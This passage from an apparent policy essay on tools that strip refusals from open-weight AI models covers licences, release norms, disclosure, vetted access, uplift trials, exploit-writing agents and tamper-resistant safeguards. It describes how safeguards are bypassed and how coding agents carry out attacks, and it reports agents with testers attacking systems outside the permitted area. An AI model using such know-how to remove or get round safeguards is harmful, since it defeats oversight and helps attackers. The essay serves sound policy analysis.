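The first Llama is a discouraging example. Meta checked each applicant and still lost control of the weights within a week, presumably because somebody with approved access shared them. The licence gave Meta grounds to complain, but Meta couldn't use it to get the weights back.

In 2025, James Jewitt and colleagues audited the licences of 1.6 million models on Hugging Face and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. When developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive terms in 35.5% of cases by releasing the result under a permissive licence. Many of them probably never read the original terms. People who use such an application may then not know that any restrictions exist, so a system that relies on each user to inform the next quickly fails.

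The audit measured what the licences said, not how people used the models. Mislabelling a harmless homework assistant counts as a violation, but using a model for fraud while keeping every notice in place doesn't. Nobody seems to have measured how often people break the restrictions on use, which would be hard for the same reason that misuse of altered models is hard to count.

Enforcing a licence depends on finding someone worth pursuing. The Heretic project had a known leader and public accounts, and it complied promptly. An anonymous uploader can open another account, and a criminal already willing to risk prison for fraud won't be deterred by a breach-of-contract claim. Licences have more influence on companies, which have addresses, bank accounts and customers who ask about legal risk. A firm that sold access to an altered Llama 3.3 would be easy for Meta to sue.

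Even then, Meta might not win, because it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights. A computer sets them during training, and American copyright requires a human author. If copyright doesn't protect weights, a developer can rely only on contract, which binds the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloaded an altered Llama from a stranger may not have agreed to any contract. Most recipients of a notice will never test this in court, because complying is much cheaper than a lawsuit.

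### Fewer models with restrictions

These clauses also matter less than they used to because many developers have stopped using them. DeepSeek's early models came with a list of forbidden uses similar to RAIL's, but the company switched to the MIT licence in 2025. Alibaba has released most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, and Z.ai has mostly used MIT for its GLM models. Neither licence restricts what people use a model for or prohibits removing its refusals. Abliteration built its paid service on GLM and DeepSeek models, and if those carried their developers' usual licences, neither developer could object on licensing grounds.

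Meta has changed how it licenses its models. It released the last Llama models in April 2025, and its new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, has what Willison (2026) approvingly called a "clean Apache 2.0 license". If somebody uploads an altered Muse Glimmer with the proper notices, Meta will have no licence term to enforce against it, although it could still object to misuse of its name.

A developer that wanted to discourage removal tools could go back to a restricted licence, but it would lose some users to competitors with simpler terms. The licence would also protect only that developer's models. People who make altered models can choose from dozens of others, and a tool like Heretic works on most of them.

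## How AI researchers decide whether to release attack code

Licences do little once a model or tool is in circulation, so a lot depends on what its makers choose to release. The best-known early attempt in AI to make that choice carefully was OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, the text generator that prompted Shevlane and Dafoe's paper.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 along with the smallest of the model's four versions, which had about 124 million parameters. It withheld the three larger versions, the biggest of which had 1.5 billion, as well as the training code and the web pages used for training. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It released the larger versions in May, August and November, and in the meantime shared the model with a few research institutions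 under legal agreements so that they could study the risks.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's output, which OpenAI did not consider good enough to rely on alone. When OpenAI released that version, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This was only mildly reassuring, because OpenAI had not released the largest version to the public before then, and spammers seldom disclose their methods.

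OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper but withheld the largest version of the model, in effect applying a stricter norm to the model than to the paper. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, rebuilt that version from OpenAI's description, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and put it online. Withholding the model had delayed public access to a comparable one by about six months. A tool that removes safeguards is much cheaper to rebuild than GPT-2 was, so withholding one would probably gain less time.

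### Conference rules in 2026

Conferences now expect authors to consider misuse, but few of their rules specifically cover code. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, rejects papers submitted without a completed checklist. On it, authors state whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, and they may answer no if they give a reason. NeurIPS suggests terms of use, limits on access or safety filters, but acknowledges that effective safeguards are hard to provide.

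This question would cover a paper released with an altered model. Authors who released only a removal tool could argue that it didn't apply to them, because a tool is neither data nor a model. The checklist also has a question about whether authors have made their code available for others to reproduce the results. An author who follows the checklist literally therefore has a reason to release the tool and no clear duty to restrict it.

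Security conferences have gone further. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) compared that year's rules at six of them. In the table, "conditional" means that a conference encourages something or requires it only in some cases.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing benefits and harms | Steps to reduce harm | Discussion of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
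| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | No explicit rule |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | No explicit rule |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No explicit rule | Required | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |

All six conferences in the comparison reserve the right to reject a paper over its ethics. USENIX Security asks the most of authors, who must explain how they reduced the harm or list the risks that remain, and say why they decided to go ahead. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS cover ethics in only a sentence or two. None of the six conferences' requirements specifically addresses releasing code. An author could count withholding it as a step to reduce harm, but could equally publish it and offer some advice to defenders.

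### What 54 papers on attack agents reported

Happe and Cito then examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 to see how they would have fared under these rules. Each paper introduced a program in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of an attack on a computer system. Happe and Cito found 35 in a database of published research and added 19 preprints that cited two of the earliest papers on the subject.

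These programs have much in common with removal tools. Anyone who obtains one can aim it at a new target without repeating the research, and it becomes more capable as language models improve. A removal tool also yields more dangerous results as open-weight models improve, even if its author never changes it. Only two of the 54 papers acknowledged that better models would make abuse more serious.

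| What the authors reported | Papers (of 54) |
|---|---|
| Protecting their own experiment, for instance by isolating it | 49 |
| Recognising that the program was dual-use | 31 |
| Releasing the code | 21 |
| Releasing attack prompts but not the full code | 6 |
| Withholding the code for security reasons, or restricting access to it | 4 |
| Taking any concrete countermeasure | 8 |

Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 24 reported no concrete countermeasure, defined as reporting a flaw to those responsible, restricting access to code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Fifteen of the 31 didn't even offer general security advice. Papers that released code or prompts mentioned dual use more often than the rest (19 of 27, against 12 of 27), so knowing about the danger evidently did not stop many authors from publishing.

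The figure of 8 probably understates how careful the authors were. Another 23 papers did not mention whether their code was available, and some of their authors may have kept it private for safety without saying so. When Happe and Cito counted all 23 as deliberate restraint and accepted general advice as a countermeasure, the total rose to 38. Most of the programs also automated known attacks, so defenders may not have needed much new advice. The survey is better evidence of what authors consider worth reporting than of how much harm their programs did.

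Nine papers described getting around a language model's safeguards, and none reported notifying the model's developer. The researchers behind three other papers had contacted developers, but about dangerous abilities they had seen in testing. Happe and Cito concluded that researchers treat bypassing safeguards as a normal by-product of their work rather than a flaw to report.

They doubt that the new rules will change this, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing risks without reducing any. They would prefer that conferences ask authors what they did to prevent harm and what harm they accept. Even that would miss many releases that come with preprints. In the survey, 68% of preprints came with code or prompts, compared with 40% of published papers, though the samples are too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

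### Two authors' reasons

Authors who do explain their decisions can reach quite different conclusions. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes software for testing how well commercial models maintain their refusals during a long conversation. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the prompts that worked, reasoning in the ethics section that their exact wording could help attackers "without commensurate research benefit". Researchers can request them from the author. Summaries of two withheld test objectives are available to "verified AI safety researchers", but the section includes no explanation of how a single author would verify them.

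Owiredu-Ashley did release the testing framework, while acknowledging that people could use it to find weaknesses to exploit. If the main concern is how much skill an attack requires, releasing the framework may be riskier than releasing particular prompts, because a developer can block a known prompt, but somebody with the framework may be able to find others. A company would also need the framework to test its own model, which is a fair reason to publish it.

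Buskila (2026), in *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, studied an open-weight medical model and published the method. In the ethics section, Buskila argues for better protection when companies deploy such models rather than secrecy about the method, which uses only changes "already obvious to any user". This argument is sound if the changes are that obvious, because nearly everyone could already use the method and s₁ is hardly larger than s₀ in the formula for added misuse. It would not justify releasing a removal tool, which attracts users mainly because it does something most of them could not do themselves.

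Buskila offers the code only on request, so the paper is easier to obtain than the code. This restriction may have been for convenience, since the ethics section gives no security reason for it.

### Whom to tell about a flaw in every model

Neither of these ethics sections follows an established procedure for reporting AI flaws. In March 2025 Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and many colleagues proposed one in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They were concerned that outsiders who found problems in general-purpose AI often had nowhere to report them, and risked losing their accounts or being sued for looking. The proposal had three parts:

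- Researchers would use a standard report that identifies the system, describes the flaw and lets others reproduce it, and would follow agreed rules while testing.
- Companies would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not only security holes, and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules.
- A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone it affects.

A coordinating centre would matter most for refusal removal, because a flaw found in one company's model often exists in its competitors' models too. CERT/CC already coordinates disclosure when a software flaw affects many vendors. Without a similar centre for AI, whoever finds the flaw has to decide whom to contact. Owiredu-Ashley notified no company, reasoning that the general weakness was already public, and Alice gave no notice of its Heretic tests either.

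Researchers who find a method that works on every open-weight model can't notify everyone who has a copy. Developers of the most widely used models should hear first, especially those about to release another model, who can still test or delay it. Companies that run open-weight models for customers come next, since they can add filters. Hugging Face and government testing bodies can also use early notice. The list should probably stay short, since early copies of the network scanner SATAN leaked.

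When a packaged tool is based on a published method, model developers already know about the weakness and would learn little from a technical report. The planned release date and a list of the models the tool works on would be more useful to them. SATAN's creators gave defenders roughly this kind of notice three weeks before its release.

Reporting a way around a model's safeguards can have consequences that neither the finder nor the developer controls. According to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, partly because of a report that people could bypass their safeguards. A company that expects such a reaction has less reason to welcome reports, which strengthens the case for agreeing on the rules beforehand.

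### Vetted access for security workers

Developers of closed models can also offer lawful users an alternative to removal tools by relaxing the safeguards for people they have checked. This gated release avoids the problem that stopped the plan to share the bird flu methods, because the companies do the vetting themselves. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels.

| Level | Who can apply | Work it covers | Target for a decision |
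|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks and writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

Individuals need a paid plan and a physical government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says that Persona, an outside company, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and must meet security standards. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. The US government helps review applications for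 the highest level. At every level, Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities, and warns that its models may still refuse some permitted work.

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. According to The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels*, Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, while Daybreak Red members can also do offensive work with a specially trained model. The programme isn't available in every region. Individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key and, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, a government ID check. OpenAI limits the work to systems that the user owns or has explicit permission to test.

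Approved users can still face restrictions or lose access. In November 2026, Blue users still faced the standard safeguards on Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models. OpenAI had also removed some Blue users because of its own technical error, then told them to reapply without promising to readmit them.

### Whether the checks drive people to altered models

Many security workers find all this too slow and intrusive. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* (2026) argues that each refusal makes an analyst go back to manual work, which can be harmful during an attack, while attackers use models that don't refuse. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes how Claude found a security problem in his product and was then blocked from continuing. He objected to waiting several days, giving up exemptions from data retention and handing over his passport or ID card with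 no assurance of approval.

Anthropic's terms are a little milder than he suggests. Its target for individuals is two days, and organisations that already have a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work. But Anthropic does require an ID check, and even two days is too long for someone whose systems are under attack.

These complaints do not show that lawful users are moving to altered models. The engineer solved his problem with GLM-5.3, an ordinary open-weight model hosted in Europe, and mentioned altered models only as something criminals use. Hugging Face also used an ordinary model, GLM-5.2, after its break-in. That episode led to fears that American safeguards would push customers towards Chinese companies, according to Aaj TV's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Some security workers surely use altered models, since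 Abliteration advertises to them, but nobody seems to have counted how many turned to one because of a delay or an ID check.

Cisco Talos similarly argues that attackers mostly don't need to remove a model's safeguards because they can choose a model that seldom refuses. If that is right, removal tools currently make less difference to attackers and defenders in cybersecurity than people debating them suggest. The tools matter more for subjects that ordinary open-weight models firmly refuse to help with, such as chemical weapons, and far fewer people have a lawful reason to need that help.

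Cisco Talos also suggests that companies in an industry could jointly fund and govern an unrestricted model. It calls the idea speculative and expects disagreements about the rules. Such an arrangement would still address part of Weidmann's objection, because the model's users, rather than a large AI company, would decide what was acceptable.

A programmer could similarly limit a removal tool to people with a good reason to use it. Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, though, the programmer could check people only once, before giving them the program, and any of them could then pass it on.

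## Trials with novices and coding agents: whether skill is still a barrier

Someone who wants an AI model's help with a crime needs a model that will answer their questions, and then has to carry out what it tells them. A removal tool helps only with the first step, so the harm it does depends partly on how hard the second is. Several research groups have tested the second step by giving AI to some people and only the internet to others.

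In the formula for added misuse, c is the chance that someone completes the remaining steps, which represents the second barrier. The trials suggest that c should include only the extra successes that the model makes possible, because some people succeed without AI and an altered model adds nothing to the harm they could do.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest trial of laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 of them were randomly assigned access to both AI and the internet, and the other 76 to the internet only. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together model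 how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals, safety training and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions.

The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3. These models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate filters that screen for dangerous requests. The trial therefore lowered the first barrier in advance and mainly measured the second.

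Four people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, as did five without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the effect is very uncertain, and AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists beforehand, and their forecasts were also too high, at 27% with AI and 12% without.

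Some of the other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though this gap could be due to chance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform novices' abilities, but weak evidence that they made no difference. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which a real attacker would have to do.

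In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, attributed many of the novices' failures to flawed plans rather than to the lack of hands-on skill that the tacit-knowledge argument predicts. The paper drew on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For one of the core tasks, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many had also asked for wrong materials and then used those, and only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

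Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate from the original count. The higher figure is probably a slight overestimate, because people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the models' wrong advice evidently caused some of the failures, and it should cause fewer as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

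Newer models still make plenty of other mistakes. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning the same general kind of laboratory work, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. The models seldom lacked basic knowledge, but they skipped checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely. Letting a model try several times produced more correct plans, but a novice might not be able to tell which plan was correct.

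### Why written tests look more alarming

Novices do much better with AI when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with or without a choice of mid-2025 models. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

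That is a large improvement, but only ten of the 57 people worked on the written questions, while the others mostly did one programming task each. Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four sets where Zhang and colleagues could compare them. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't mean the novices had become experts.

The laboratory trial used many of the same models, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. A model can often answer a written question in full, and models working alone frequently did better than the novices using them. In a laboratory, a person has to know what to ask, notice when the advice is wrong and do the work by hand. Some of this is easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

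Anthropic's earlier tests fit this pattern. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows that Claude Opus 4 improved people's results 2.53-fold in a trial about acquiring biological weapons, but that a laboratory trial with eight people found no evidence of a benefit. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that professional scientists also get less help from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere.

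Small differences in reliability also matter more in long procedures. In a ten-step procedure with no second attempts, a novice with a 70% chance of getting each step right will finish about 3% of the time, and one with an 80% chance about 11%. A model that gives slightly better advice at every step could therefore raise the final success rate a lot. This is one reason not to assume that the 2025 laboratory result still holds. A member of the trial team, writing in GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, suggested repeating such trials every six months and said it is not yet known whether they overestimate or underestimate real effects.

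In Zhang and colleagues' study, almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, so a removal tool would have added little for questions like theirs. But a model would be more likely to refuse an open request for a weapon than a test question.

AI helped on all but one set of problems. Everyone working on that set had received the published paper that explained the underlying method, and people without AI scored slightly higher than people with it (0.58 against 0.53). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper gave people much of the help they would otherwise have got from AI. If so, a paper and a model can partly replace each other. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

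### Trials in cybersecurity

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, so a model can do more of the work itself. But in 2025, people struggled even with a model's help. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at the research institute RAND for the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, and half of the participants used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

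Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience.

Refusals slowed people down in the RAND trial. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests. A model without refusals would have saved them time, but it probably would not have helped most of them complete the harder attacks, where refusals were not the main obstacle.

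A few months later, in April 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues tried the same attacks with Claude Code, a coding agent that writes and runs programs itself (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agent completed every attack in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used no real security knowledge in their requests and intervened only when a program got stuck.

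The researchers operated the agent themselves, so this was not a trial with novices. Nobody was defending the target computers, so a real attack would be harder. But the challenges were identical to those in the earlier trial, which makes this the clearest evidence of how quickly such trials go out of date. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI also estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cybersecurity tasks AI could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and newer models have exceeded that trend.

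An experiment with experienced security testers showed that skill still matters for harder work. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 testers into pairs by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair a coding agent. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical practice network.

| | Testers with AI | Testers without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
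| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Reached internal systems | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked something outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The agent working alone found many weaknesses but never got into the internal systems, while most testers who worked with an agent did. A tester without AI had the highest individual score, 158. A novice with an agent might therefore do well against exposed, poorly maintained computers but still fail to get deep into a company's network.

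Yu and colleagues got past the first barrier by choosing a suitable model, so they didn't need a removal tool. They used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash partly because it seldom interrupted authorised testing over safety. This supports Cisco Talos' view that attackers can often do the same.

Criminals were slow to benefit from AI, at least until recently. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes a study, to be presented in June 2026, which found that criminals were experimenting with AI tools but "it's not delivering them real benefits in their own work". The evidence must predate the presentation, so it may not reflect the newest agents. It still shows that a capability demonstrated in a test doesn't immediately lead to crime.

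### Agents that turn a description into working code

Coding agents could also lower the first barrier by writing a removal tool for someone who has only the paper. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to depend on programs that more skilled people had written, but an agent can now write them on demand. Tests in which agents reproduce published research or known software flaws provide the closest evidence of how reliably they can do this.

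The best-known test of the first kind, PaperBench (2025), requires agents to rebuild machine-learning papers from scratch. *NatureBench* (2026) lists many successors, in fields from medicine to astrophysics. Others include *RECLAIM* (2026), which covers the claims of machine-learning papers, and *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), which covers social science.

Reproducing a whole paper is harder than building a removal tool. To reproduce a paper, an agent has to repeat the experiments and get similar results, whereas a removal tool only has to work. An agent building a tool could also start from the code that Arditi and colleagues released. A low score on a reproduction test would therefore be little reassurance that agents can't build removal tools.

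Software flaws are a better comparison because an exploit either works or doesn't. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a group of agents that starts from the public record of a flaw, sets up the vulnerable program and tries to produce a working exploit. *FORGE* (2026) reports CVE-GENIE's results along with those of several similar projects.

| Project | Flaws attempted | Success rate |
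|---|---|---|
| Agents using GPT-4 | 15 known flaws, with descriptions | 87% |
| PoCGen | A selected set in JavaScript packages | 77% |
| CVE-GENIE | 841 known flaws in 22 programming languages | 51% |
| CVE-Bench | 40 critical flaws in web applications | 13% at best |

These rates depend heavily on which flaws the researchers chose. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025), agents did well on flaws in simple software libraries but consistently failed on services with several connected parts and a login. CVE-GENIE's 51% is more informative than the 87% because its sample was larger and more varied. CVE-GENIE spent an average of $2.77 on each flaw, and 198 of its failures came from reaching a limit on time or cost, so a user who allowed more of either might do better.

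Agents have since had some success with the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent reproduced 47 known kernel flaws at one setting and 56 at a higher one. It took tens of minutes per flaw and cost an average of $4 to $5, including failed attempts.

CVE-GENIE and similar systems need a copy of the original vulnerable program, which isn't always easy to obtain or set up. This hardly limits removal tools, because anyone can download an open-weight model. But none of these projects on software flaws involved removing refusals, so their success rates are only a rough guide to success at that task.

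### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The speed of agents matters most in the days around a disclosure. Security researchers reported the two critical PHP flaws of October 2026 after using OpenAI and Google models to look for them. PHP's developers planned to announce the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, together with the fixes, but Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that the news leaked a day early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would write exploits before website owners could install the fixes.

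The developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Proofs of concept were already appearing by then (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026). Website owners around the world rushed to patch (Kerner, *PHP2Shell explained*, 2026). The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

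The first attempted attacks came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and many more followed soon after the fixes. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, called this "mass activity". But according to SC Media UK, the only known successful attacks by 26 October were on decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. The two accounts are probably compatible, since one appears to count attempts and the other successful break-ins. The leak can't explain the attempts on 17 October, because it came later. Either somebody had found the flaws independently, or the news had already reached a few people.

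On 26 October, after the fixes, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a related flaw that would not get an emergency fix. A month later, another flaw reopened the same route of attack, according to *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026).

This episode weakens the case for limited disclosure. Withholding an exploit protects people only until attackers write their own. Writing one could take a skilled person days or weeks, but if an agent can do it in under an hour, defenders gain very little time. Older data on exploit code may therefore overstate how much publishing the code helps attackers today.

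Defenders can move faster too, and the PHP developers and website owners seem to have avoided the worst damage by doing so. Project Zero and Anthropic adopted shorter deadlines the following month for the same reason, but moving faster works only when somebody can supply a fix.

### If an agent can build the tool

People can ask an agent to build a removal tool, so restricting these tools seems to gain little. But it also seems to follow that papers now need the care that publishers once reserved for tools.

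In the earlier invented example, a paper enabled 1 of 100 people to misuse a model and a tool enabled 60. Suppose a coding agent now lets 30 of the 100 build their own tool from the paper. Publishing the paper then enables 30 people, and releasing a finished tool adds another 30 instead of 59. Restricting the tool would still help, but about half as much as before, while restricting the paper would help far more than it did. If agents could help all 60, restricting the tool would achieve nothing once the paper was published.

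The first conclusion holds only if the agent doesn't refuse. Some agents do refuse, and *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes that refusals reduce the number of exploits that models attempt. But Claude Code carried out RAND's simulated attacks in response to simple requests. A request for a removal tool may be even harder to screen, since researchers ask for similar code when they study how refusals work.

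Someone whose coding agent refuses to help write a removal tool can switch to an open-weight model that seldom refuses, or to one whose safeguards have been removed. Removal tools therefore make it easier to find a willing agent, because a model altered with one tool could help write the next. A company that hosts an agent could monitor this work, but nobody could monitor it on a private computer. Restricting ready-made tools could be useful even if it only pushed some people towards hosted agents.

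It also assumes that people know what to ask for and can judge the result. A user can easily see whether a model has stopped refusing, but may not notice that a badly made tool has damaged the model's other abilities. Even the experienced testers in Yu and colleagues' experiment submitted many reports that did not hold up, and reviewers rejected a quarter of the findings from the AI group. Thousands of people have already tried a popular tool like Heretic. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people still find a coding agent daunting to install, but they expect this obstacle to shrink quickly.

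Restricting a paper is useful only if the paper gives a coding agent something it didn't already have. Papers on the 2024 method for removing refusals no longer do, because agents can read about it in many places. Withholding another description of it would inconvenience researchers and protect almost nobody. A paper on a new method, particularly one that defeats a sturdier safeguard, could add substantially to what agents can do.

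Even then, leaving out the details might not be enough. The biosecurity board wanted the bird flu papers to announce their main result without the methods, which could have worked because filling in the gaps in that field takes months of laboratory work. In software, an agent might fill them in from a short summary, just as attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch. Authors who wanted to keep such a method from attackers might have to delay announcing that it exists. This would hold back other researchers much more than leaving out a program, because they could not check the result or start work on a better safeguard in the meantime.

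## Open models after release: whether disclosure can lead to a repair

A better safeguard can protect only models that developers have not yet released. Ted Lieu, a California congressman, called this "a difficult problem" in August 2026. He said companies can't fix an open-weight model because "once they release them onto the internet, people just take them" and change whatever they want (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

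The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to stop offering the old one, but people who already have the old one can keep it. Software companies also have customers who never install updates, but most of those customers would benefit from updating because the flaw exposes them to attack. Someone who has removed a model's refusals did it on purpose and doesn't want them back, so even a perfect patch wouldn't stop them. Firesheep led to a repair because a few companies controlled the vulnerable websites, and nobody has that kind of control over copies of a model.

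Disclosure can still lead to better safeguards on later models and closer monitoring by hosting companies. It also gives governments and businesses time to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Preparation helps more against some harms than others. Website owners patched the PHP flaws within days, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that biological attacks will be much harder to defend against. In a July 2026 post he wrote that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. He thought testing before release should settle such questions.

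### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A trained refusal makes a model decline to use something it knows. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it by removing dangerous material from the training data. If this works, an attacker gains much less by removing the refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The filtered models did poorly on questions about those threats but about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

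Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. But a developer has to do it before training starts, so it can't fix a model that already exists. It would also make the model less useful to a scientist studying dangerous viruses for good reasons, and the tests of unrelated subjects would not reveal this.

The study's main limitation is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and a much more capable one might infer some of what its developer had filtered out.

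Filtering also works better for some harms than others. Detailed knowledge of biological weapons is specialised enough to separate, at least roughly, from most of biology. But the knowledge needed to attack computers overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, and a model needs no special knowledge to write an abusive story. A developer could filter out a great deal and still leave the model able to cause those two harms.

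Another objection is that a model without knowledge of a danger may not recognise it. Someone could ask for help with one harmless-looking step of a weapon project, and a model with better knowledge might recognise the step's purpose. This is a reasonable worry about models that still have their refusals, but it matters much less once somebody has removed them, because a model that recognises the danger and helps anyway is no safer than one that doesn't recognise it. A hosting company can also check requests with a separate model that has the knowledge.

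### Safeguards meant to resist alteration

Other researchers have tried to protect models that already contain dangerous knowledge. They want safeguards that survive changes to the weights, or at least make those changes slow and expensive. Researchers have since undone some of these protections, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes them as relatively brittle.

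It is hard to make a safeguard in an open model last. An attacker with a copy of the model can try to remove the safeguard as often as they like, in private, using methods that didn't exist when the model was released, while the developer gets only one attempt per release. A breakable safeguard could still be worthwhile, because raising the cost of removing it from a few dollars to many thousands would put removal out of reach for most people. But if somebody breaks it once and publishes the method as a packaged tool or uploads the altered model, everyone else avoids that cost.

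Disclosing a way around an open model's safeguards is most like disclosure in software security when it happens before the model's release. The developer can then still strengthen the safeguard, delay the release or keep the weights private. The developer loses those options on release, so developers who want useful reports should give outside testers the model early, and testers with a new method have a good reason to share it privately with the developer first.

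### What removal adds as models grow

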